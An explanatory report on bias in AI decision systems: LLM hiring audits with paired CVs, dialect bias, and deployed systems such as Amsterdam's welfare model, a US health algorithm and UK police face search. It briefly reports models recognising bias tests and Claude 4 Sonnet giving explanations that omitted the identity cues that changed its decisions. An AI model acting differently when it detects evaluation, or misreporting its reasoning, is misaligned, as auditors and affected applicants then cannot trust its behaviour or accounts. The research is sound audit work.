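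Baksi and colleagues also tested models on detecting toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Models often flag harmless comments merely because they contain an identity term such as "queer". Removing all mentions of these terms from the fine-tuning data reduced the bias only in a model that had no pretraining. The pretrained BERT classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that BERT had learned this from insults on the web, which cleaning the comments could not undo.

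The title of their paper is therefore too strong, and so is the abstract's claim that even slight changes in how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect. Balancing had no effect in their own experiment, and the toxicity task shows that bias from pretraining can persist. Fine-tuning data mattered more in these two tasks, both of which sort English text into fixed categories.

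Many firms now skip fine-tuning and only write prompts, and in that case bias does carry over. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, compared models' original biases with their biases on tasks set by a prompt. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, and at least 0.98 for age in question answering. This is unsurprising, since prompting doesn't change the model. But the researchers also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even when the model was told to be fair.

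### Changing the text a model learns from

If prompts cannot reliably remove bias, developers might try to remove it from the pretraining text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports encouraging results from trying this with small models. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the text about 59 per cent longer. Bias normally grows steadily during pretraining, but the added sentences largely prevented this. With longer training, the model's command of language came close to normal. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from swapping genders. Repeating the training with different random starting points gave similar results.

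Removing text has less predictable effects. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their pretraining data. Two tests measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, for example that Italy is full of "lazy" rather than "diligent" people. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, ranked by a quality filter, raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

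Some of these changes may be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on the same data from different random starting points, overall scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The 25 data sets also came from a project that varied sources and quality filters, so comparing them provides little evidence of what a deliberate attempt to remove bias could achieve.

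*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use to remove harmful text. The filters removed harmful text, but they also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the remaining data. A filter that discards hostile passages about a minority may also discard much of what members of that minority write about themselves.

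Post-training can also introduce bias. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score possible answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4 per cent less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream American English, and often gave the African American English texts lower scores. A developer could therefore carefully clean the pretraining text and still teach the model to disfavour a dialect during post-training.

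### Tests with paired CVs

Stereotyped sentences are only indirectly related to hiring, so other researchers repeat Collier's test with language models, using CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of identity.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real American job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates with typically Black and typically white names, answering "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women. The table shows the gaps in "yes" answers for five models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates.

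| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white or male candidates. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they didn't experiment with training, and the trend depends on a single older model. The web text used to train the newer models contains bias, so a model can evidently pass this kind of test without clean pretraining data.

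Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller gaps in five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Kimi K3. They sent 40,726 requests to rate, rank or make yes-or-no decisions about job applications, loans and emergency patients. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. In hiring, Black and white candidates' chances of being shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the models rated Black candidates 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. The test could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring of more than about a twentieth of a place, but it could not rule out similarly small penalties in lending or medicine. It used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

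The result can also depend on what the model is asked to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions with different combinations of gender and ethnicity. All five models gave men higher estimates on average, by 1 to 2.8 per cent, whether the model played an ordinary or a senior recruiter. When GPT-4o-mini played an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

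However, the men's and women's CVs also differed in their descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male versions still received higher estimates from three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four playing a senior one. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

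### Dialect and other indirect cues

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared the effects of names, which are an obvious thing for developers to test, and dialect, which is less obvious, across 19 models and over four million judgments. When short biographies differed only in the name, all 19 models were more likely to call a Black person hireable than a white person, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But 18 of the 19 were less likely to call the Black person self-disciplined.

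Törnberg then wrote the same short texts in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammatical rules. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in the vernacular, by 30.5 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them. The penalty was about ten times as large as the advantage from a Black name. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model compares both versions side by side, as it might when ranking applicants.

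Törnberg proposes that post-training corrects the biases that auditors can easily find. This would also explain why Yahia and colleagues saw stereotypes persist through post-training while Gao and colleagues saw the hiring gap reverse. Törnberg compared finished models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The hireability result comes from only 15 pairs of introductory texts, each containing many features of the dialect. Few people write a CV that way, so the penalty seems more likely to matter in a chat or a transcribed interview.

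A model that can infer someone's background may not use it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney, without names and with identical language skills. Only a section on community work and interests hinted at the applicant's background. Nine open-weight models identified the background 76 per cent of the time on average, and every time when the hints were strong. In a separate test, the models scored the applicants' suitability out of 100, and any common difference between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was less than 0.13 points. However, this test might have missed differences in shortlisting, because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

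Applicants who write their CVs with a language model may add such hints without meaning to. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* had several models write German CVs from the same qualifications under different names. Even after the researchers anonymised the CVs and made the wording gender-neutral, other models could find strong signs of gender but only weak signs of ethnicity.

### Adding realistic details

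*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that pass a simple fairness test stay fair in more realistic conditions. With a short prompt that included a warning against bias, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models tested. The researchers then kept the warning and added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

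All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and smaller gaps favoured women. The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted the diversity slogans from the careers page, so the slogans were not the cause. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent identity had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, so a recruiter would not have found the bias by reading them.

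Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing how the models work internally. They averaged a model's internal activity separately for Black and white candidates in a set of artificial examples, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model processed a CV, they shifted its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model normally doesn't have.

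These tests were still simpler than real recruitment, and most lacked detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that did include job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models but used minimal prompts, so their results do not rule out larger gaps when an employer adds its own instructions.

### What paired tests miss

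A well-made paired test changes only a name or other cue, so any difference in the model's answers can be attributed to that cue. But the design of the test can also affect the answers. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, applicants from minorities appeared to win only 39 per cent as often as Anglo-Australians, far below the 80 per cent rule of thumb used in the United States. When they allowed ties, most models rated at least 94 per cent of the pairs equal and the disparity disappeared. The models had mainly been choosing whichever CV came first. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

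Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several identical applications under different names and later asked them what the request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked the identical applications equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications, only 2 per cent of the answers mentioned such a test. Developers who want to know how a model treats real applicants should therefore test it with varied applications.

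Even a perfect paired test covers only part of what happens in deployment. It usually has no information about who would do the job well, so it cannot measure true positive rates, and it omits what recruiters do with the model's advice. Most importantly, it makes the two groups identical except for the cue, whereas real applicants differ in other ways. For example, a model that looks only at employment history and recommends everyone without a gap would pass a paired test, because changing a man's name to a woman's would not affect its recommendation. It could still recommend men twice as often as women, as in the earlier hiring example.

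## Amsterdam's test of a reweighted welfare model

Amsterdam built a system to screen welfare applications and found that it was biased against migrants. The city reweighted the training data, confirmed that most of the bias was gone, and in 2023 used the model on incoming applications. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether removing bias from training data prevents discrimination once a system is deployed.

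### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. This may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

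In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect vulnerable people from this debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

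The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam therefore consulted outside experts, tested for bias and let journalists examine the model.

The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and advised the city, still opposed the project. In March 2022 it argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a risk factor, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The city removed age and some other features but continued the project.

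### What the model learned from

Smart Check used 15 features, such as earlier welfare benefits, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. None of them recorded a protected characteristic, and the city also left out postcodes because they were likely proxies for such characteristics. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

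The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was therefore trained on people whom caseworkers already found suspicious, but it would be used to assess everyone who applied.

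City staff could also interpret the label subjectively, as the city admitted. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could inherit any bias in the caseworkers' past decisions.

### The first model's errors

The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications that it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

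| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

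Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applications that did not deserve investigation, which was 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent for Dutch ones. The remaining 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applications did deserve it, at least in the judgement of the staff. These base rates are much closer to those in the training data than to the rate in ordinary practice, where caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent, so the table may be a poor guide to how the model would treat a typical applicant.

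The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and women than men.

Rambachan and Roth's work on bias reversal may explain why a model trained on the caseworkers' investigations reversed their bias. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to investigators on weaker grounds, a model trained on the results could rate both groups as less risky and flag more non-Dutch applicants and men. The base rates of 47 and 60 per cent fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the groups, or labels biased against non-Dutch applicants. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

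### Why the city equalised the false positive share

The city wanted to spread the harm of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the false positive share, the share of each group wrongly investigated. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups.

There is a good case for starting from the harm. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that the risk of discrimination depends partly on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get mistakes corrected. The false positive share is also practical to monitor, because staff need to check only the applications the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications had nothing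 wrong with them.

However, equal shares can leave false positive rates unequal, as in the tax office example. If the city had brought the share to 14 per cent in both groups, with the base rates unchanged, the false positive rate would have been 26 per cent for Dutch applicants (14 / 53) and 35 per cent for non-Dutch applicants (14 / 40).

### What reweighting achieved before launch

To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each past investigation in training. The weights followed the pattern that the reweighing formula produces when one group has a higher rate of positive labels.

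| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | More weight | Less weight |
| Not worth investigating | Less weight | More weight |

The model had no feature for nationality, so the new weights could affect its scores only through features associated with nationality, such as past benefits or addresses. Even so, after reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share in the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

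Other gaps remained or grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants increased substantially. The difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also increased substantially, to the disadvantage of parents. The city's bias analysis hadn't covered parenthood, and Lighthouse Reports found the problem later. The new weights may have led the model to assign more risk to features common among parents, though the figures do not show how.

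Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a correction for one characteristic can also hide unfairness within a group. For example, if a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of migrant men and 15 per cent of migrant women, and the two groups are equally large, the overall rate for migrants is 10 per cent. The model will look fair if it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

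Outsiders cannot check for this in Amsterdam because they have seen only totals. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran. The city returned confusion matrices for single characteristics, such as gender or Dutch citizenship, but not for combinations of them.

The city also failed to reproduce its original split of the data into training and test records. If some records in the new test set had been used in training, the results could look better than they should. The city's new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign of manipulation, but small differences in these figures deserve little confidence.

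### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own pages it started in April and ended in July or August. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

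The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, although the city had built it to reduce them. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers chose.

The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The fewer false positives are hard to reconcile with the journalists' account of more investigations with the same success rate, which should produce more false positives. The two analyses may have used different baselines. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening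 during the pilot, so the city could not compare both methods on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed that comparison.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

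### Why the bias reversed

The pilot's threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases are positive will tend to give ordinary applications scores that are too high. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold. But a low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the model started making more mistakes about Dutch applicants and women.

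Overcorrection may explain the change in nationality bias, since reweighting lowered the scores of people who resembled non-Western applicants in the records, but the reweighted model had treated the groups almost equally in the earlier tests. The reversal for sex is even harder to attribute to reweighting, because the city made no correction for sex and the reweighted model was still biased against men before the pilot. If the city changed nothing else about the model, the reversal must have come from the applicants, the staff who judged them, or chance.

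The pilot's applicants could have differed from those in the earlier data, because the training data covered people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate and the earlier test covered applications made more than a year before the pilot. But the simplest kind of distribution shift, a fall in the base rates, would probably have harmed non-Dutch applicants. In the example above, both groups start with a false positive share of 14 per cent. If the false positive rates stay at 26 per cent for Dutch applicants and 35 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, but only a tenth of the applications in each group now deserve investigation, the false positive share rises to 24 per cent for Dutch applicants and 31 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. A reversal against Dutch applicants would require another change, such as in how the features relate to problems in an application.

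The staff's judgements might also have changed, because their conclusions affected applicants during the pilot but not before it. Suppose the model flagged 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group had nothing wrong with their applications. If staff wrongly confirmed ten of those 40 flags for non-Dutch applicants and none for Dutch ones, the city would count 30 false positives among non-Dutch applicants and 40 among Dutch ones. Staff bias against non-Dutch applicants would then make the model look biased against Dutch applicants.

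There is no direct evidence that this happened. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for Groot Wassink, reports that research the city gave its council in October 2023 found discrimination and racism in the municipal organisation. But that finding concerned the organisation as a whole, not these applications.

Chance is also a serious possible explanation for the difference between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would be 12.2 per cent, or about 18 more people. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same relative difference would appear by chance only about one time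 in 30. The 22 per cent figure therefore means little without the number of people it is based on. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch applicants and immigrants as substantial, which makes chance a less convincing explanation there.

These explanations are compatible, and the available totals are not enough to determine how much each contributed. The city ran only the reweighted model in the live pilot, so the trial doesn't show that reweighting was worse than leaving the data unchanged. But nearly equal results on one set of applications did not guarantee equal results on the next. Agrawal et al. and Black et al. found the same in their experiments, but in Amsterdam a wrong prediction could lead to an investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong.

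### Whether improving one measure must worsen another

Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the city's difficulty to mathematics, arguing that if groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another". This is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorem, which shows that an imperfect model cannot equalise certain measures all at once when base rates differ, but does not rule out narrowing every gap.

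A better model could narrow all of the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Suppose it correctly flagged 40 more of every 1,000 Dutch applicants than Amsterdam's first model did, and wrongly flagged ten fewer of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 13.5 |
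| True positive rate | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.5 |

The false discovery rate, the city's chosen measure, is also easier to combine with other measures than the false positive rate is. It equals the false positive share divided by the selection rate. If a model flags 30 per cent of each group, including 10 per cent of each group wrongly, its false discovery rate is one third for both, whatever their base rates. With Amsterdam's base rates, the false positive rates would still differ, at 19 per cent for Dutch applicants and 25 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

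Lighthouse Reports nevertheless found a real trade-off, in which the gap in false discovery rates grew as the gap in false positives shrank. Reweighting gave the model no new information about who had made a mistake, so it mostly changed which people bore the errors. Both the trade-off and the worse outcome for parents resulted from what the city did to this model, and the theorem did not make them inevitable. To narrow all the gaps together, the city would probably have needed better features or more reliable labels.

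### Going back to caseworkers

When the city ended the pilot, it returned to a process that it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision, and that many of the criticisms of the model also applied to the caseworkers. The city's leaders had made a similar argument a few weeks before the project ended, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local court of audit. They wrote that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias.

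They had a point, since a model's errors are easier to count and correct than a whole department's. But the comparison with caseworkers was only as reliable as the judgements about which flags were mistakes, and the pilot gave the city little reason to think this model was fairer. De Zwart rejected the choice between the model and caseworkers, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

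In 2024 the city planned a different experiment, which would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Groot Wassink announced the trial in a letter, conceding that the city could not prevent human bias entirely. Weerts warns that selective checks distort the picture of a group. Random checks could supply what Smart Check's training data lacked, a measure of how often problems occur among people nobody suspected, as long as staff apply the same standard to everyone.

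## Audits of other deployed systems

Amsterdam changed its training data and then measured the model on real applicants, which hardly any other organisation has done. Auditors usually study a deployed system from outside, using whatever records or software they can get. They can often show that it treats groups differently, but they can rarely change the training data and test the system again. But in two well-known cases, developers responded to an audit by changing what their systems learned, and researchers measured the disparity again.

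### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms at a large teaching hospital. They had its scores, the data it used and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent.

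At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

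The cost records were accurate, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The problem was using cost as a proxy for illness, much as the imaginary employer in the first section used punctuality as a proxy for good work.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent under the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

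The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

This is some of the best evidence that changing the data can reduce a real system's disparity. But the 84 per cent figure was calculated from stored records, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients entered a programme afterwards or whether their health improved. Counts of chronic conditions also miss undiagnosed illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the remaining disparity may be larger than it looks. The gain came from choosing a new prediction target, not from removing bias from the cost records.

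### Face analysis before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. They could not see the models or the training data, so they submitted 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and counted the errors. The software rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

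The three companies released new versions of their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these on the same photographs in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
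| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Better data probably explains part of the improvement. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and collected more images across skin tones, sexes and ages, but it had also improved the classifier, so the audit cannot separate the effects of the two changes. As in Suresh and Guttag's smile detector example, one group had too few examples and there was little reason to doubt the labels.

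Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, did badly in the second. This suggests that publicity from the first audit prompted the other three companies to act, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much their products had improved over the same period.

Raji and Buolamwini measured the gain on official portraits, not in live use. People in these portraits are well lit and face the camera, and the companies knew by then which kind of photographs critics would test. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from identifying them, which is what police want the technology to do.

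### Rotterdam's welfare risk score

Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a model that scored welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the model learned from known cases of fraud and used 315 variables, including the person's neighbourhood, enrolment in language courses, household composition and history with partners.

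The city gave Lighthouse Reports information about the model after a formal request. The journalists could then run the model on anonymised data about residents and see how the score changed with different characteristics. A non-Dutch mother who was struggling financially had one of the highest-risk profiles, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

A test of this kind shows which factors affect a model's output, which outsiders seldom learn. It does not show how often the city investigated such mothers by mistake. Measuring that would require knowing which of them had broken the rules, but the city's records of past fraud depended on whom its staff chose to investigate.

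Both the labels and the features therefore look suspect, but nobody retrained the model on better data to find out how much each mattered. The city stopped using risk scores after an internal investigation. (The table in van Schie and colleagues' chapter gives 2021 as the model's last year, but the abstract says 2023.) Deleting the language and neighbourhood variables would probably have lowered migrants' scores. But it might not have been enough to prevent discrimination, because Amsterdam's first model had no such obvious proxies and still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

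Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have spotted the problem before launch by comparing the list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare, in which officials had long treated single migrant mothers with suspicion. That seems right for Rotterdam, because its list was so revealing, but the method would work less well on a list like Amsterdam's. It would also miss problems in the labels. For example, the Dutch police removed the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background from their crime prediction system before its national launch in 2017, but the system kept learning from past crime reports.

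### Face searches on the Police National Database

In Britain, the size of a disparity has depended on a setting that the police can adjust without changing the training data. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs of people the police have detained. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search algorithm. The algorithm scores each photograph for similarity to the suspect's face, and a threshold determines which photographs the officer sees.

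The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It included the volunteer in the database for 3,513 searches and left them out for 3,914.

When the volunteer was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in all but three searches. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return the right person above the threshold. The gaps between groups appeared mostly when the volunteer was not in the database. Any photograph above the threshold is then a mistake, and the false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one such photograph. The table shows both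 rates, and its last four columns give the false positive rate for each group.

| Threshold | True positives, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
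| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent. The problem therefore mostly affects Black women, which the combined figure for Black people does not show. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives for everyone in the test, without any change to the algorithm or its training data. The algorithm also missed more people at that threshold, and it found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white ones and 87 per cent of Black ones. When it misses someone, the police lose a lead and a victim may be let down, but no innocent person becomes a suspect.

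A false match puts someone in the database at risk. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person being searched for, so each group's risk depends partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7. Black women would make up 37 per cent of these candidates if police searched equally for all six groups, but 9 per cent if searches matched arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women account for only about 1 per cent of the arrests it used, so their share of false candidates would still be about nine times their share of searches.

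*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs knew of the bias more than a year before the Home Office published these results in December 2025. After a briefing in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

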